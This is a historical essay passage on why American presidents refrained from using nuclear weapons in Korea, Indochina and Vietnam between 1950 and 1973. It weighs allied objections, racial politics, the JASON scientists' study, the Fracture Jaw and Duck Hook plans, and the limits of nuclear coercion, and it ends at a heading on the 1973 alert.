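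The British government kept raising the question of consultation. Herbert Morrison, the Foreign Secretary, did so again in September 1951, according to Jessup's *Memorandum of Conversation*. After Eisenhower took office, American officials told Morrison's successor, Anthony Eden, that Truman's assurance had been personal and had never bound the United States. A White House file shows that Eden accepted this and hoped Eisenhower would give Churchill, prime minister again since 1951, a private assurance of the same kind.

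Britain gained more say over the use of its own airfields. According to a State Department record, when officials looked for the agreement that covered American bombers flying from Britain in a war, they found only a note of a conversation between an ambassador and a foreign secretary. In January 1952 the two governments publicly agreed to decide jointly whether to use the bases in an emergency. This gave Britain something close to a veto over American bombers flying from its bases, but no veto over those based elsewhere, such as on Guam.

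Attlee's visit probably did not prevent an atomic attack. Truman had not authorised one, and the Joint Chiefs already doubted that the bomb would work well in Korea and wanted to save it for Europe. Some allies made the same argument. A Canadian government memorandum of 3 December, summarised in the University of Toronto's *Korea and the Atomic Bomb*, warned that atomic attacks in Korea would threaten alliances and waste the "ultimate strategic weapon in an area ...".

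### Bermuda

Eisenhower met Churchill and the French prime minister, Joseph Laniel, in Bermuda in December 1953. On the first day he told Churchill that if the Communists deliberately broke the Korean armistice, the United States expected to strike back with atomic weapons at military targets, but not at cities. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Churchill replied that he "quite accepted this". He was pleased that he could now tell Parliament he had been consulted in advance and had agreed.

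At dinner the next day, Churchill and Eden were less accommodating. They said American thinking about atomic weapons was several years ahead of British thinking, which was itself ahead of the rest of the world's. According to Dulles's *Memorandum of Conversation*, they feared that the United States would do something most of the world would find morally repellent. After an attack, they preferred that the United States wait, if it could, for public opinion to develop, which they thought would happen quickly. They did not ask Eisenhower to renounce the bomb.

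According to the Eisenhower Foundation, Churchill also told Eisenhower that using atomic weapons in Korea might start a wider war with the Soviet Union and lead to the destruction of London.

It is hard to find a decision that the Bermuda conference changed. In a roundtable on Jones's book (Maddux, Grosser and colleagues, 2011, *Roundtable XII 24*), the historian James Matray summarises Jones as arguing that the British persuaded Eisenhower to abandon immediate nuclear use as the response to Chinese aggression. This claim seems too strong. Churchill had accepted such a response in Korea, at least at first. Three days after the Bermuda dinner, Eisenhower told the United Nations that atomic weapons had virtually achieved conventional status in the American armed forces, and a year later he was still insisting on the freedom to use them first in Europe.

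Allied opinion gave the State Department a larger part in military planning. The National Security Council asked the department to report on the political implications of the Joint Chiefs' latest plan for Korea. On 3 December, in *Memorandum by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff*, Bowie (1953) told Dulles that the department could not do so usefully until it understood the plan better.

### Dien Bien Phu

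The best example of an ally stopping American military action is from spring 1954. Vietnamese Communist forces had besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in north-west Vietnam, and France wanted American air strikes. Congressional leaders told Dulles in early April that they would support intervention only if allies, above all Britain, joined in. Churchill's government refused later that month because it doubted that bombing would save the garrison and feared a war with China. The Americans did not attack, and the garrison fell on 7 May.

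Britain's refusal mattered because Congress had made British participation a condition, and because Eisenhower did not want to fight alone for a French colony. A president more eager to intervene might have argued with Congress, but Eisenhower had doubts and could let the British take the blame. Britain refused to join any intervention, so its refusal reveals little about how much weight its objections to atomic weapons carried.

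American officials considered using atomic weapons. A Pentagon study group estimated in April that three tactical bombs could break the siege. A State Department adviser warned Dulles that if he even raised the idea with the French, the news would leak and cause an outcry in allied parliaments.

Georges Bidault, the French foreign minister, later said that Dulles took him aside in Paris in April and offered him two atomic bombs. Dulles denied it, and a senior French diplomat suggested that Bidault, who was exhausted, had misunderstood. A firm offer is unlikely, because American law restricted even what the government could tell Britain about atomic weapons. But on 30 April Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security assistant, recorded a discussion of whether to let France have a few of the "new weapons". Perhaps Dulles asked a loose question and Bidault took it as an offer.

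Eisenhower's biographer Stephen Ambrose reports that the president told Cutler they must be crazy to think of using such awful things against Asians for the second time in less than ten years. If the report is accurate, it is excellent evidence that both race and moral revulsion influenced him. But Ambrose's source was an interview with Eisenhower long afterwards, and archivists have since found reason to doubt how many such interviews took place. Cutler's note from the time contains a more ordinary objection, that the bomb would probably do little good in the jungle.

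### "The white man's weapon"

State Department officials had made the racial argument before Truman's press conference. On 8 November 1950 John Emmerson, a specialist on East Asia, warned that people around the world would react far more strongly to an atomic bomb than to ordinary bombs that did the same damage. If the next atomic bomb also fell on Asians, he wrote, it would confirm their fear that the United States reserved the weapon for use against them.

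Jones finds that this view was widespread among American and British officials by the end of 1950. He grants that Asian opinion carried little weight early in the Korean War, but thinks it mattered more from the mid-1950s, when newly independent countries that had joined neither side in the Cold War began to speak up together.

The first big shock came on 1 March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Radioactive fallout reached a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, outside the announced danger zone. The crew developed radiation sickness, and one of them died that September. The American military handled the affair so insensitively that many Asians took it as a sign of how little their lives counted. Jones argues that the incident linked the memory of Hiroshima with American racial discrimination, and that Asians connected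 the test with the war in Indochina because it happened just before the siege of Dien Bien Phu.

In April 1955 leaders of 29 Asian and African countries met at Bandung in Indonesia and called for a ban on nuclear weapons. The United States was then making nuclear threats against China over islands in the Taiwan Strait. Jones thinks the conference contributed to what he calls a "modest nuclear epiphany" in Dulles, who began to doubt that the United States could use nuclear weapons in a limited war without suffering too much political damage. By 1957 Dulles was telling the National Security Council that Asians associated nuclear weapons with "the hated doctrine of white supremacy". Eisenhower changed his language too, telling the British foreign secretary in 1958 that using nuclear weapons meant crossing "a completely different line", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats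 and Alerts*.

The accusation that the bomb was only for Asians was wrong about American plans. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons early and heavily if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe. In a 1955 exercise its forces simulated hundreds of nuclear strikes, many of them on West German territory, and estimated civilian casualties in the millions. The accusation made more sense for local wars. The historian Balázs Szalontai points out in the roundtable that American leaders said openly that they might use nuclear weapons in such wars against opponents who did not have them, and most of those wars were in Asia.

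Asian opinion was also less uniform than American officials made it sound. Matray complains that Jones relies heavily on a few leaders, particularly Jawaharlal Nehru of India. Jones replies that he was studying what American officials believed about Asians, not what Asians thought. That is a fair defence of the book, but it leaves open how well those officials judged the reaction they feared. Indian newspapers attacked the Bravo test and largely ignored Soviet ones. Pakistan and Indonesia welcomed China's first nuclear test in 1964, while India condemned it. The Japanese had obvious reasons apart from race to oppose nuclear weapons, since the United States had dropped two on Japan and American bases made the country a likely target for more.

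### Did the objections change decisions?

Pierre Grosser, another historian in the roundtable, asks how much weight race deserves relative to the other reasons for restraint, and says that Jones never ranks them. Jones replies that race was one of several factors, but not the leading one. One way to test how much race mattered is to look for cases where officials knew about the racial objection but had a strong reason to use nuclear weapons anyway.

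In 1957 Dulles opposed sending nuclear weapons to South Korea, partly because of how Asians would react. But the Pentagon wanted them there, and Dulles himself wanted to cut the cost of the large South Korean army, so he gave way. The United States installed nuclear missiles in South Korea and Taiwan in 1957 and 1958. In the early 1960s a senior State Department official warned that using nuclear weapons early in a Korean war would look like a "racist strategy", but early use remained central to American planning for a war there.

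The objection mattered more in Japan, whose government could have closed American bases. The Pentagon suggested bringing the nuclear components of bombs into those bases without telling the Japanese government, but the State Department would not consider it. The comparison suggests that Asian opinion restrained the United States most where the objectors controlled something the United States needed.

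In October 1964 George Ball, the Under Secretary of State and the leading sceptic about the Vietnam War in Johnson's government, warned colleagues that a nuclear attack would cause profound shock in Japan and "among the nonwhite nations on every continent". In a February 1965 memorandum to Johnson, also quoted in Tannenwald (2003), *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*, Ball wrote that nuclear attacks on China would expose the United States to the charge that it was willing to use such weapons "against non-whites only". He also thought they would create almost irresistible pressure for the Soviet Union to become heavily involved.

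Ball was probably giving Johnson more reasons for a view Johnson already held. Johnson's senior advisers later said that by 1964 he had privately decided not to use nuclear weapons first, except perhaps against an overwhelming Soviet attack in Europe. Ball's racial arguments did not always persuade him. In a July 1965 memorandum, *A Compromise Solution for South Vietnam* (reproduced by Teaching American History), Ball told Johnson that no "white ground force of whatever size" could win a guerrilla war among Asians, but Johnson still sent the troops.

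Dean Rusk, by then Secretary of State, may also have listened most closely to the Asians who agreed with him. On a trip in April 1964, two anti-Communist leaders gave him opposite opinions. Chiang Kai-shek, who ruled Taiwan, told him that nuclear war in Asia would be wrong. General Nguyen Khanh, South Vietnam's leader, said the United States could use anything it wanted against China. Rusk repeated Chiang's opinion to the National Security Council and later to the French ambassador. He had good reason to report it, since Chiang might have been expected to welcome almost any attack on Communist China, although Tannenwald notes that he must also have feared a Chinese counterattack on Taiwan. But Rusk himself found nuclear weapons abhorrent, above all because they would kill so many civilians, and Khanh's permission did not change his view.

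### Principle or calculation

Officials' fear of being called racist was mainly political, although the accusation itself was moral. Most of the officials who brought up the charge thought it was false. They resented it and worried that the United States would lose its bases in Japan or the goodwill of India.

The racial objection was also narrower than a nuclear taboo, since it applied only to Asia and was compatible with plans to use thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe. But it could help a taboo to grow, because officials who spent years explaining why they could not use the bomb on Asians got used to thinking of it as unusable. Dulles, who in 1953 had wanted to destroy the "tabu", was by 1957 explaining to his colleagues why the taboo was so strong.

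The evidence from these years suggests that political consequences explain American restraint better than the other explanations do. Fear of retaliation comes a close second, because Churchill feared for London and Japan for its own cities. The objections affected what American presidents said in public and where they kept their weapons, but there is no clear case in which they stopped a president who had otherwise decided to use the bomb. None of Truman, Eisenhower and Johnson is known to have made that decision in these years.

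## 1961 to 1972: nuclear use considered and rejected in Vietnam

In Vietnam the United States had a stronger motive to use nuclear weapons than in Korea, and far more of them to spare. About 58,000 of its soldiers died, and it eventually lost the war. It had more than 25,000 warheads by 1962, so it did not need to save bombs for Europe. It had about 2,400 warheads on land around the western Pacific at the start of 1963, and about 3,200 by mid-1967.

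North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, so deterrence can explain American restraint only if it came from North Vietnam's patrons, the Soviet Union and China. The Soviet Union could hit American cities, and China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964. By 1967 China had also sent 170,000 troops to North Vietnam, according to *The Nuclear Taboo*, an article in *History Today*. American officials therefore had to judge how both countries would respond if the United States used the bomb.

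### If China came in

The main American plan for defending mainland Southeast Asia, issued in September 1962, had a nuclear annex. Tannenwald reports that in 1964 the Joint Chiefs thought nuclear attacks would be more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese intervention. At a conference in Honolulu that June, Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific, said he could not hold off the Communists on the ground without tactical nuclear weapons. Opponents of nuclear use feared it would lead to war with the Soviet Union.

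In early 1966 the director of the CIA asked his staff to think through a possible war with China. A February note sketched how it might develop. Chinese troops would outnumber the Americans near the border between North and South Vietnam, and the United States would use low-yield nuclear weapons on the battlefield. It would then attack airfields in North Vietnam and southern China, and finally drop larger bombs deep inside China, perhaps starting with its nuclear installations.

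The staff answered a month later in the CIA's *Use of Nuclear Weapons in the Vietnam War* (1966). They thought China might pull back but would more likely fight on. Its troops would spread out, stay so close to the Americans that bombs would endanger both sides, and wage guerrilla war behind the front. The Soviet Union would denounce the United States but not enter the war, and would almost certainly not give China nuclear weapons.

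These judgments weakened both sides' arguments. The Joint Chiefs were too optimistic about what the bomb could do if the Chinese would keep fighting, and the danger of a world war was smaller than the opponents feared if the Soviet Union would stay out.

The CIA was much more certain about opinion in the rest of the world. It predicted "widespread and fundamental revulsion" that the United States had broken a "20-year taboo", almost regardless of the circumstances. A British government that failed to condemn the attack would probably fall, and NATO would be badly shaken. Japan would probably restrict the use of American bases and might renounce its defence treaty with the United States. More countries would want their own nuclear weapons.

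Yet the CIA expected some governments to be glad to see the Chinese regime destroyed, whatever they said in public. It thought the reaction would be milder if the United States used the bomb as a last resort to save Southeast Asia from a Chinese invasion. The political damage would also depend heavily on whether the weapons worked. After a quick success, "many would forgive the US once the danger receded". The worst outcome would be to use nuclear weapons repeatedly and still not win, because the United States would then suffer all the political damage for nothing.

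### The JASON study

In the spring of 1966 the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official suggest that the United States "toss in a nuke" now and then, so that the enemy would never know what to expect. The remark appalled Dyson and three other members of JASON, a group of scientists who worked on problems for the Pentagon each summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*. People at the Pentagon were also talking about using nuclear weapons to block the mountain passes between North Vietnam and Laos. The four decided to work out what the weapons would achieve.

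The other three were Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright. In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967) tried to avoid moral and political judgments and keep to technical military analysis. They assumed that the United States would attack only military targets in the area of ground fighting and spare civilians as far as it could. They spent three man-months on the work and called nearly all their conclusions tentative.

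The scientists based their estimate of how many weapons a nuclear campaign would need on Rolling Thunder, the conventional bombing of North Vietnam. In the year from March 1965, American aircraft flew more than 28,000 attack sorties, or individual flights, against targets such as bridges, barracks, trucks and trains. A study at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, had found that one nuclear weapon could replace about 12 conventional sorties. At that rate, replacing the year's sorties would take about 2,400 weapons. Because the Air Force had stopped bombing for 37 days of that year, the scientists raised the estimate to about 3,000 for a full year. Even that many would not cut off the Viet Cong, the Communist guerrillas in South Vietnam, who could still bring in supplies on their backs and on bicycles.

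Airfields, bridges and missile sites made good nuclear targets, but troops usually did not, because the Americans could not find them. In one American exercise, a reconnaissance plane flew eight sorties over tanks, guns and infantry positions and spotted none of them. In war games where armies fought large battles in the open, nuclear strikes caused about 100 casualties each on average. The scientists thought it extremely unlikely that the United States could sustain even that rate in Vietnam. Conventional cluster bombs were also a more cost-effective way to attack troops in the open.

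RAND's own war games had made nuclear weapons look much more effective. In one, 208 weapons killed 140,000 invaders in 30 days. But the players had marched an army of 310,000 men through mountain passes within a few days, and Dyson and colleagues thought RAND's results were probably ten times too high. The Joint Chiefs' argument about China has the same weakness, because a Chinese army that walked south in small groups over several months, as the North Vietnamese did, would offer few targets.

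The scientists also considered blocking the passes. Several hundred 100-kiloton weapons could knock down the forest across the trails, but "a tree can only be blown down once". They guessed that one man could clear ten feet of trail a day, so 50,000 men would clear about 2,800 miles in a month.

Radioactive fallout was no better as a barrier. To stop people from walking across a front, the United States would have to explode one megaton for every 20 miles, every two weeks. A 100-mile front would require 130 megatons a year, nearly twice the yield of the American arsenal in 1953. People living 200 miles away would receive about 400 rem of radiation in a year if the wind blew towards them half the time, which the scientists considered a lethal threat.

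"Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia" found that American forces were better nuclear targets than their enemy. They were concentrated in 14 bases, which contained about 70 target areas full of men, aircraft and stores. Enemy units could already get close to almost any base on foot. If those units fired about 100 ten-kiloton weapons from just outside the perimeters, they would practically wipe out American fighting power in Vietnam. Even single explosions at three of the bases might kill 5,000 Americans, as many as were then dying in the war each year. China could not supply enough weapons for a sustained campaign, but the Soviet Union easily could.

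This warning is more speculative than the analysis of targets. The known Soviet tactical weapons were too heavy for guerrillas to handle, so Moscow would have had to be willing and able to provide lighter ones. The CIA doubted that Moscow would arm even China. The JASON scientists thought Moscow might feel compelled to act to keep its standing among Communists and the credibility of its deterrent, but they did not claim to know what it would do. American planners could not be sure either, and half a million of their soldiers would have been at risk if Moscow did supply the weapons.

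The scientists also worried that guerrillas elsewhere would try to get nuclear weapons. They concluded that the political effects of American first use would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic".

Moral revulsion prompted the study, but hardly any of it appears in the text. The four scientists presumably chose military arguments because they expected the Pentagon to listen to them. So people who wrote official papers full of targets and yields may still have had moral objections. The scientists' revulsion may also have biased their analysis, but they took many of their figures from military studies and credited the bomb with real advantages against airfields and bridges.

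### Khe Sanh and Fracture Jaw

In January 1968 North Vietnamese troops were gathering around Khe Sanh, an American base near the border with the North. Johnson feared it would become his Dien Bien Phu. *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Milonopoulos, 2018) uses papers from Johnson's presidential library to reconstruct what followed.

On 31 January Robert Ginsburgh, a military aide on the National Security Council staff, warned General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that the question of tactical nuclear weapons would come up if the base was in danger of falling. Ginsburgh wanted any plans "very very very closely held". The next day Wheeler asked General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, and Admiral Ulysses Sharp, Felt's successor in the Pacific, whether there were suitable targets and what the arguments for and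 against using nuclear weapons would be. Sharp replied that a group on Okinawa was already well advanced with a plan code-named Fracture Jaw.

Johnson apparently knew nothing about it. On 2 February Walt Rostow, his national security adviser, told him only that he wanted to prevent a crisis in which the generals would ask for nuclear weapons. Johnson spoke to Wheeler that evening, and Wheeler sent him Westmoreland's opinion. Westmoreland thought he should not need nuclear weapons in the present situation. If it changed dramatically, he wrote, either nuclear or chemical weapons would be "active candidates for employment". The next day Rostow took the blame for letting Ginsburgh raise the subject.

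The planning continued for another week. Then Senator Eugene McCarthy, who was running against Johnson for the Democratic nomination, said in a 9 February interview that he knew of demands for nuclear weapons in Vietnam. The same day Senator William Fulbright asked Rusk about reports that nuclear specialists had visited the country. On 10 February Westmoreland approved his part of the plan. Within hours Wheeler told Sharp not to send it to Washington unless the Chiefs asked for it or a critical situation arose. On 12 February Sharp ordered Westmoreland to stop all work on Fracture Jaw and make sure nobody ever spoke of it. One of Johnson's aides later recalled that the president was extraordinarily upset when he learned of the planning and forcefully had it shut down.

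Johnson told reporters on 16 February that, as far as he knew, the Joint Chiefs and his cabinet secretaries had never "considered or made a recommendation" about using nuclear weapons. Milonopoulos regards this as carefully worded but accurate. That seems too generous, because the Chiefs' chairman had asked for targets and for arguments on both sides, which would normally count as considering nuclear use.

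The episode shows that Johnson did not want his generals to ask him for nuclear weapons, but not why. His talk with Wheeler on 2 February did not stop the planning, but the leak did within days, so fear of a public outcry was probably the immediate reason it ended. The messages that Milonopoulos quotes don't mention Soviet or Chinese retaliation. Johnson never had to choose between using nuclear weapons and losing Khe Sanh, because the base held without them.

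### Duck Hook

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969 and wanted to end the war quickly on good terms. That July he warned Hanoi through a French intermediary that if the peace talks had produced no solution by 1 November, he would resort to "measures of great consequence and force". Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, had a small group of aides plan those measures under the name Duck Hook. He told them he refused to believe that a "little fourth-rate power like North Vietnam" had no breaking point.

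Duck Hook began as a plan to lay mines outside North Vietnamese ports, and grew to include heavy bombing. Kissinger's staff also considered nuclear options, according to a planning paper of 13 September that Burr and Kimball (2015) published. One was the "clean nuclear interdiction" of three passes between North Vietnam and Laos, which probably meant a small airburst that would leave little fallout. The JASON scientists had said that nuclear weapons could block passes of this kind only for weeks or months. Another option was a nuclear attack on two railway lines to China.

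By 2 October, the papers prepared for Nixon raised nuclear use only as a question. The main military plan did not mention nuclear weapons, but an attachment included the line, "Should we be prepared to use nuclear weapons?" *Nixon White House Considered Nuclear Options Against North Vietnam, Declassified Documents Reveal* (Burr and Kimball, 2006) says that these papers may never have reached Nixon. The papers also do not show whether he or Kissinger asked for nuclear plans. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported at second hand that Kissinger told an aide the administration's policy was not to use nuclear weapons, but that he did not rule out using one device to block a railway pass to China.

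Nixon cancelled Duck Hook sometime between 2 and 6 October. Opponents of the war had called national demonstrations for 15 October and 13 to 15 November, just before and just after the attack was due to begin. In late September Nixon told Kissinger that he wanted to attack before the first, and that he feared "a massive adverse reaction" before the second. He also doubted that the public would support an operation lasting three to six months. His Secretaries of State and Defense opposed the operation, and North Vietnam had ignored his threats.

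Burr and Kimball think a severe critique by Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, very likely influenced Nixon. But Laird's memorandum is dated 8 October, so if Nixon had decided by the 6th, as they write elsewhere, Laird must have persuaded him in some other way.

The demonstrators were protesting the war and did not know that Kissinger's staff had discussed nuclear weapons. They helped stop an offensive that would have been mostly or entirely conventional. This is good evidence that public opinion restrained Nixon, but weak evidence that public horror of nuclear weapons in particular did.

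### The secret alert

Nixon did not want the Communists to take the cancellation as weakness. From 13 to 30 October he had American nuclear forces around the world secretly raise their readiness. The measures were supposed to be "discernible to the Soviets" without being threatening. Bombers stopped training flights and stood ready on the ground, and destroyers shadowed Soviet merchant ships on their way to North Vietnam. In the last few days B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew over Alaska.

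The alert overlapped with a scheduled exercise in which American commanders around the world would practise sending orders for nuclear war. Intelligence officers warned that the Soviets might intercept those orders while watching real bombers prepare. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, and the Pentagon cut back the exercise instead.

Even with the full classified record, the State Department's historians could not give a definitive account of the alert, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011). Burr and Kimball connect it to Vietnam, citing a message to Wheeler that said Kissinger wanted to show the Soviet Union that the United States was getting ready for anything "on or about 1 November 1969". That was Nixon's deadline for Hanoi, so they are probably right. Neither Hanoi nor Moscow gave way, but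 China put its own forces on alert.

### "I'd rather use the nuclear bomb"

In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam launched a major offensive. On 25 April Nixon and Kissinger were discussing how to escalate the bombing when Nixon said, "I'd rather use the nuclear bomb." Kissinger answered that this "would just be too much". Nixon asked whether the idea bothered him and said, "I just want you to think big." The tape became public decades later. The Independent's *Nixon wanted to drop nuclear bomb on Vietnam* leaves open whether Nixon was serious or trying to provoke Kissinger. The historian Stanley Karnow told CBS News that the remark did not make nuclear use a real option.

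Burr and Kimball take the remark more seriously because Nixon was comparing a nuclear attack with bombing North Vietnam's dikes, which he also favoured. Bombing the dikes would have flooded farmland and villages, and he assumed that a nuclear attack on some other target would kill fewer civilians and still shock Hanoi and Moscow. But sparing civilians can't have been the main attraction, because on another tape he says of civilian casualties, "I don't give a damn." He backed off after Kissinger and others expressed doubts, and ordered a large conventional escalation in May.

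### What they remembered

According to The VVA Veteran, Rusk wrote in his memoirs that "we never seriously considered using nuclear weapons in Vietnam". That may be true of Johnson and his closest advisers, but the commanders who planned Fracture Jaw did seriously consider it. Rusk also wrote that nobody could have stopped fallout from drifting to Japan and the Philippines. This would have been a serious objection to a large campaign of ground bursts, but not to a few small air bursts. His moral revulsion seems to explain his position better.

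Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense under Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1983 that he had privately urged both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, and that he believed they had agreed. Records from the time only partly support his account. In Honolulu in June 1964, he said that a major ground war would raise a serious question of having to use nuclear weapons at some point. That November, he told colleagues that he could not imagine a case in which they would consider using them. He may have changed his mind, or in June he may have been describing official plans that he privately rejected. When he wrote the 1983 account, he was publicly campaigning against first use, which gave him a reason to remember himself as consistent.

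Other recollections are also shaky. Anthony Lake, one of Kissinger's aides, said he did not remember any nuclear planning in 1969, although he co-wrote a memorandum that September advising that Nixon should not have to face the question of using tactical nuclear weapons in the middle of the operation. Westmoreland's 1976 memoir called it a mistake not to have considered small nuclear weapons, but in February 1968, when he could have pressed for them, he told Wheeler that he did not expect to need them.

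Nixon's memoirs fit the record better. He wrote that he had rejected both nuclear weapons and an attack on the dikes because the uproar at home and abroad would have given his administration the worst possible start. He had similar worries about the demonstrations in 1969. He did not claim that he had thought nuclear use was wrong, although saying so would have made him look better.

Fear of political damage therefore best explains Nixon's restraint, and it probably also explains how quickly Johnson's government shut down Fracture Jaw. Doubts about military usefulness mattered nearly as much, because the enemy offered few good targets and the CIA expected the political damage to be worst if the weapons failed. Fear of retaliation explains the reluctance to attack China better than it explains the decision not to use a few bombs around Khe Sanh. The evidence for a taboo is stronger for Vietnam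 than for Korea. In 1953 Eisenhower and Dulles had treated the moral objection as other people's prejudice, whereas in the 1960s the Secretary of State held it himself and the Secretary of Defense later said he had opposed any first use. This objection did not carry over to the next administration, whose planners drew up nuclear options within eight months of taking office.

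## 1948 to 1973: what nuclear threats gained without a detonation

Nixon's alert of October 1969 was an attempt at nuclear coercion, the use of a nuclear threat to influence what an opponent does. A government can make such threats for decades without carrying one out. If these threats had usually worked, presidents would have had less reason to drop a bomb, and nobody would need a taboo to explain why they didn't.

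*Compelling with the Bomb?* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) notes that both theory and earlier studies suggest compelling an opponent is harder than deterring it. An opponent can obey a deterrent threat by doing nothing, and can say it never meant to act. To obey a compellent threat, it has to stop or reverse something, usually while others are watching. People also fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new, an argument that Perkovich (2017) repeats in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*.

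Nuclear threats are also hard to believe. In *Standoffs*, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) argue that nuclear weapons cannot seize a town or free hostages, and might destroy the thing in dispute. A state can use them to punish an opponent, but if it burned a city to win a territorial dispute, it would face sanctions and isolation and give other countries a reason to build bombs. An opponent who understands this may ignore the threat. A strong taboo makes nuclear threats even less believable, because few people fear a threat they think its maker could not bear to carry out. This gave Eisenhower and Dulles another reason to want the "tabu" gone.

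Schelling's partial answer was that a leader who would never order a nuclear war might still raise the chance of one, for example by putting forces on alert, since an accident or misjudgment could then start it. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that leaders seldom do this because they dislike giving up control.

### Bombers without bombs, 1948

When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, Truman supplied the city by air and sent B-29s to Britain. The bombers looked like those that had attacked Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they could not carry atomic bombs. According to Dingman, the press described their flight as a training mission, and many people took it as a show of resolve.

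It is not clear how Stalin interpreted the bombers' arrival. He may have known that the aircraft were ordinary ones, because Donald Maclean, a British diplomat in Washington who spied for the Soviet Union, had access to some Anglo-American atomic secrets. If Truman hoped the bombers would end the blockade, they did not do so quickly. It lasted until May 1949, about ten months after they arrived, and by then the airlift had kept the city supplied through a winter.

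Downes and Glaser class the episode as deterrence, and by that standard it looks somewhat more successful, since Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport aircraft. But nobody has shown that Stalin meant to shoot them down, and he had good reason to avoid a war with the United States regardless of where it kept its B-29s.

American leaders doubted at the time that the bombers sent to Britain during the Berlin crisis had contributed directly to a settlement, but Dingman finds that they later came to see the episode more favorably. By the Korean War, officials of both parties believed that a mixture of resolve and restraint had worked over Berlin. In July 1950 the Pentagon ordered General Curtis LeMay, head of the Strategic Air Command, to send bombers to Britain again.

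Truman was warier of open threats. That same month, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter proposed asking the United Nations to approve use of the bomb. Truman declined, although he told his cabinet that the Soviets were "seventy percent bluffers". In January 1951 Stuart Symington, a senior official formerly at the Air Force, called the bomb America's "political ace". Acheson replied that it was a "political liability", and that threatening to use it would "frighten our allies to death" without worrying the Soviets.

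### Did a threat end the Korean War?

Dulles gave the best-known account of a successful nuclear threat. In January 1956 he told *Life* magazine that he had sent Beijing an "unmistakable warning" in 1953 that the United States would use nuclear weapons if the armistice talks did not make rapid progress. He thought it "a pretty fair inference" that the warning had worked. Dingman points out that Dulles was answering partisan critics at the start of an election year.

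Evidence of the warning is hard to find. The usual candidate is a conversation in New Delhi on 21 May 1953, when Dulles told Nehru that if the talks failed, the United States would probably make a greater military effort and might widen the war. He did not mention the bomb, and Nehru later denied passing on any threat. Downes and Glaser, who cite the historian Rosemary Foot among others, conclude that the evidence does not support any of the supposed channels for the threat, and they list Korea in 1953 as a case with no nuclear threat.

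The timing is an even bigger problem for Dulles's account. Stalin, who had encouraged the Chinese to keep fighting, died on 5 March, and within two weeks his successors decided to seek an end to the war. The main obstacle in the talks was what to do with prisoners who did not want to go home. On 30 March Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, proposed handing them over to a neutral country. That was the day before Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" had to go, and seven weeks before the National Security Council adopted the Joint Chiefs' plan. Zhou cannot have been responding to a warning that Dulles gave in late May.

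It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that the Communists may have hurried the last step because they expected Eisenhower to be more ruthless than Truman. The talks were still stuck on details in May, and the Communists accepted the final American terms in early June. Downes and Glaser allow that this may be a success among the cases they leave out. But the war was also a heavy burden on China, and American aircraft had begun bombing North Korea's irrigation dams in May. A vague fear of the bomb would be one pressure among several, and nobody has found a way to separate its effect from the others.

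American threats had at least one effect that Washington did not want. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence*, Zhou met several generals in May 1952 to plan military spending, and whether to start a nuclear weapons programme was among the most hotly debated questions. Zhou worried that China lacked the scientists and materials, but Chinese leaders' experience of what they called nuclear blackmail in Korea was an argument for trying.

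### The Taiwan Strait, 1954 to 1955 and 1958

After losing the Chinese civil war, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists held Taiwan and several small islands close to the mainland, including Quemoy and Matsu. China shelled Quemoy in September 1954. *China versus the United States* recounts another bombardment of the offshore islands, which began in 1958. In both crises American leaders thought they might need nuclear weapons to defend the islands.

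The threat in the first crisis was public. In March 1955 Dulles spoke of using tactical nuclear weapons if war broke out. When a reporter asked Eisenhower about this on 16 March, he said he saw no reason not to use them against strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". On 23 April, at the Bandung conference, Zhou offered to negotiate with the United States, and the shelling soon died down.

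This looks more like a success than Korea does, because China certainly received the message and the crisis eased a few weeks later. But that does not show that Mao had given up an invasion, and Chinese sources that have since become available suggest he had no plan to take Quemoy soon. He had already gained from the crisis, since his forces had captured the main outpost of one island group in January and the Nationalists had then abandoned the rest. Zhou also wanted to look reasonable to the Asian and African governments at Bandung.

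In August 1958 China began a much heavier bombardment of Quemoy. The Joint Chiefs' plans called for nuclear strikes on Chinese airfields if the fighting spread, but Eisenhower insisted on beginning with conventional weapons. He sent a large fleet, and the United States put howitzers on Quemoy that could fire nuclear shells. The Chinese could see the ships and guns but could not know how reluctant he was to use nuclear weapons. Zhou offered talks on 6 September, and Khrushchev warned Eisenhower the next day that an attack on China would be an attack on the Soviet Union. In October China suspended the shelling, then resumed it on alternate days.

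By then the US Navy had escorted enough supply ships to break the blockade of the island, which would have been a good reason to stop even without the howitzers. Eisenhower also told the British privately that year that using nuclear weapons would be a grave step, which suggests his threat was less firm than it looked.

Downes and Glaser count both crises as deterrence because the United States wanted China not to take the islands. But the United States also wanted China to stop a bombardment already under way, which is closer to compellence. Perkovich reports that Sechser and Fuhrmann examined ten reputed successes of nuclear coercion, including the first crisis, and found some doubt, "often considerable doubt", about each.

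### The alert of October 1973

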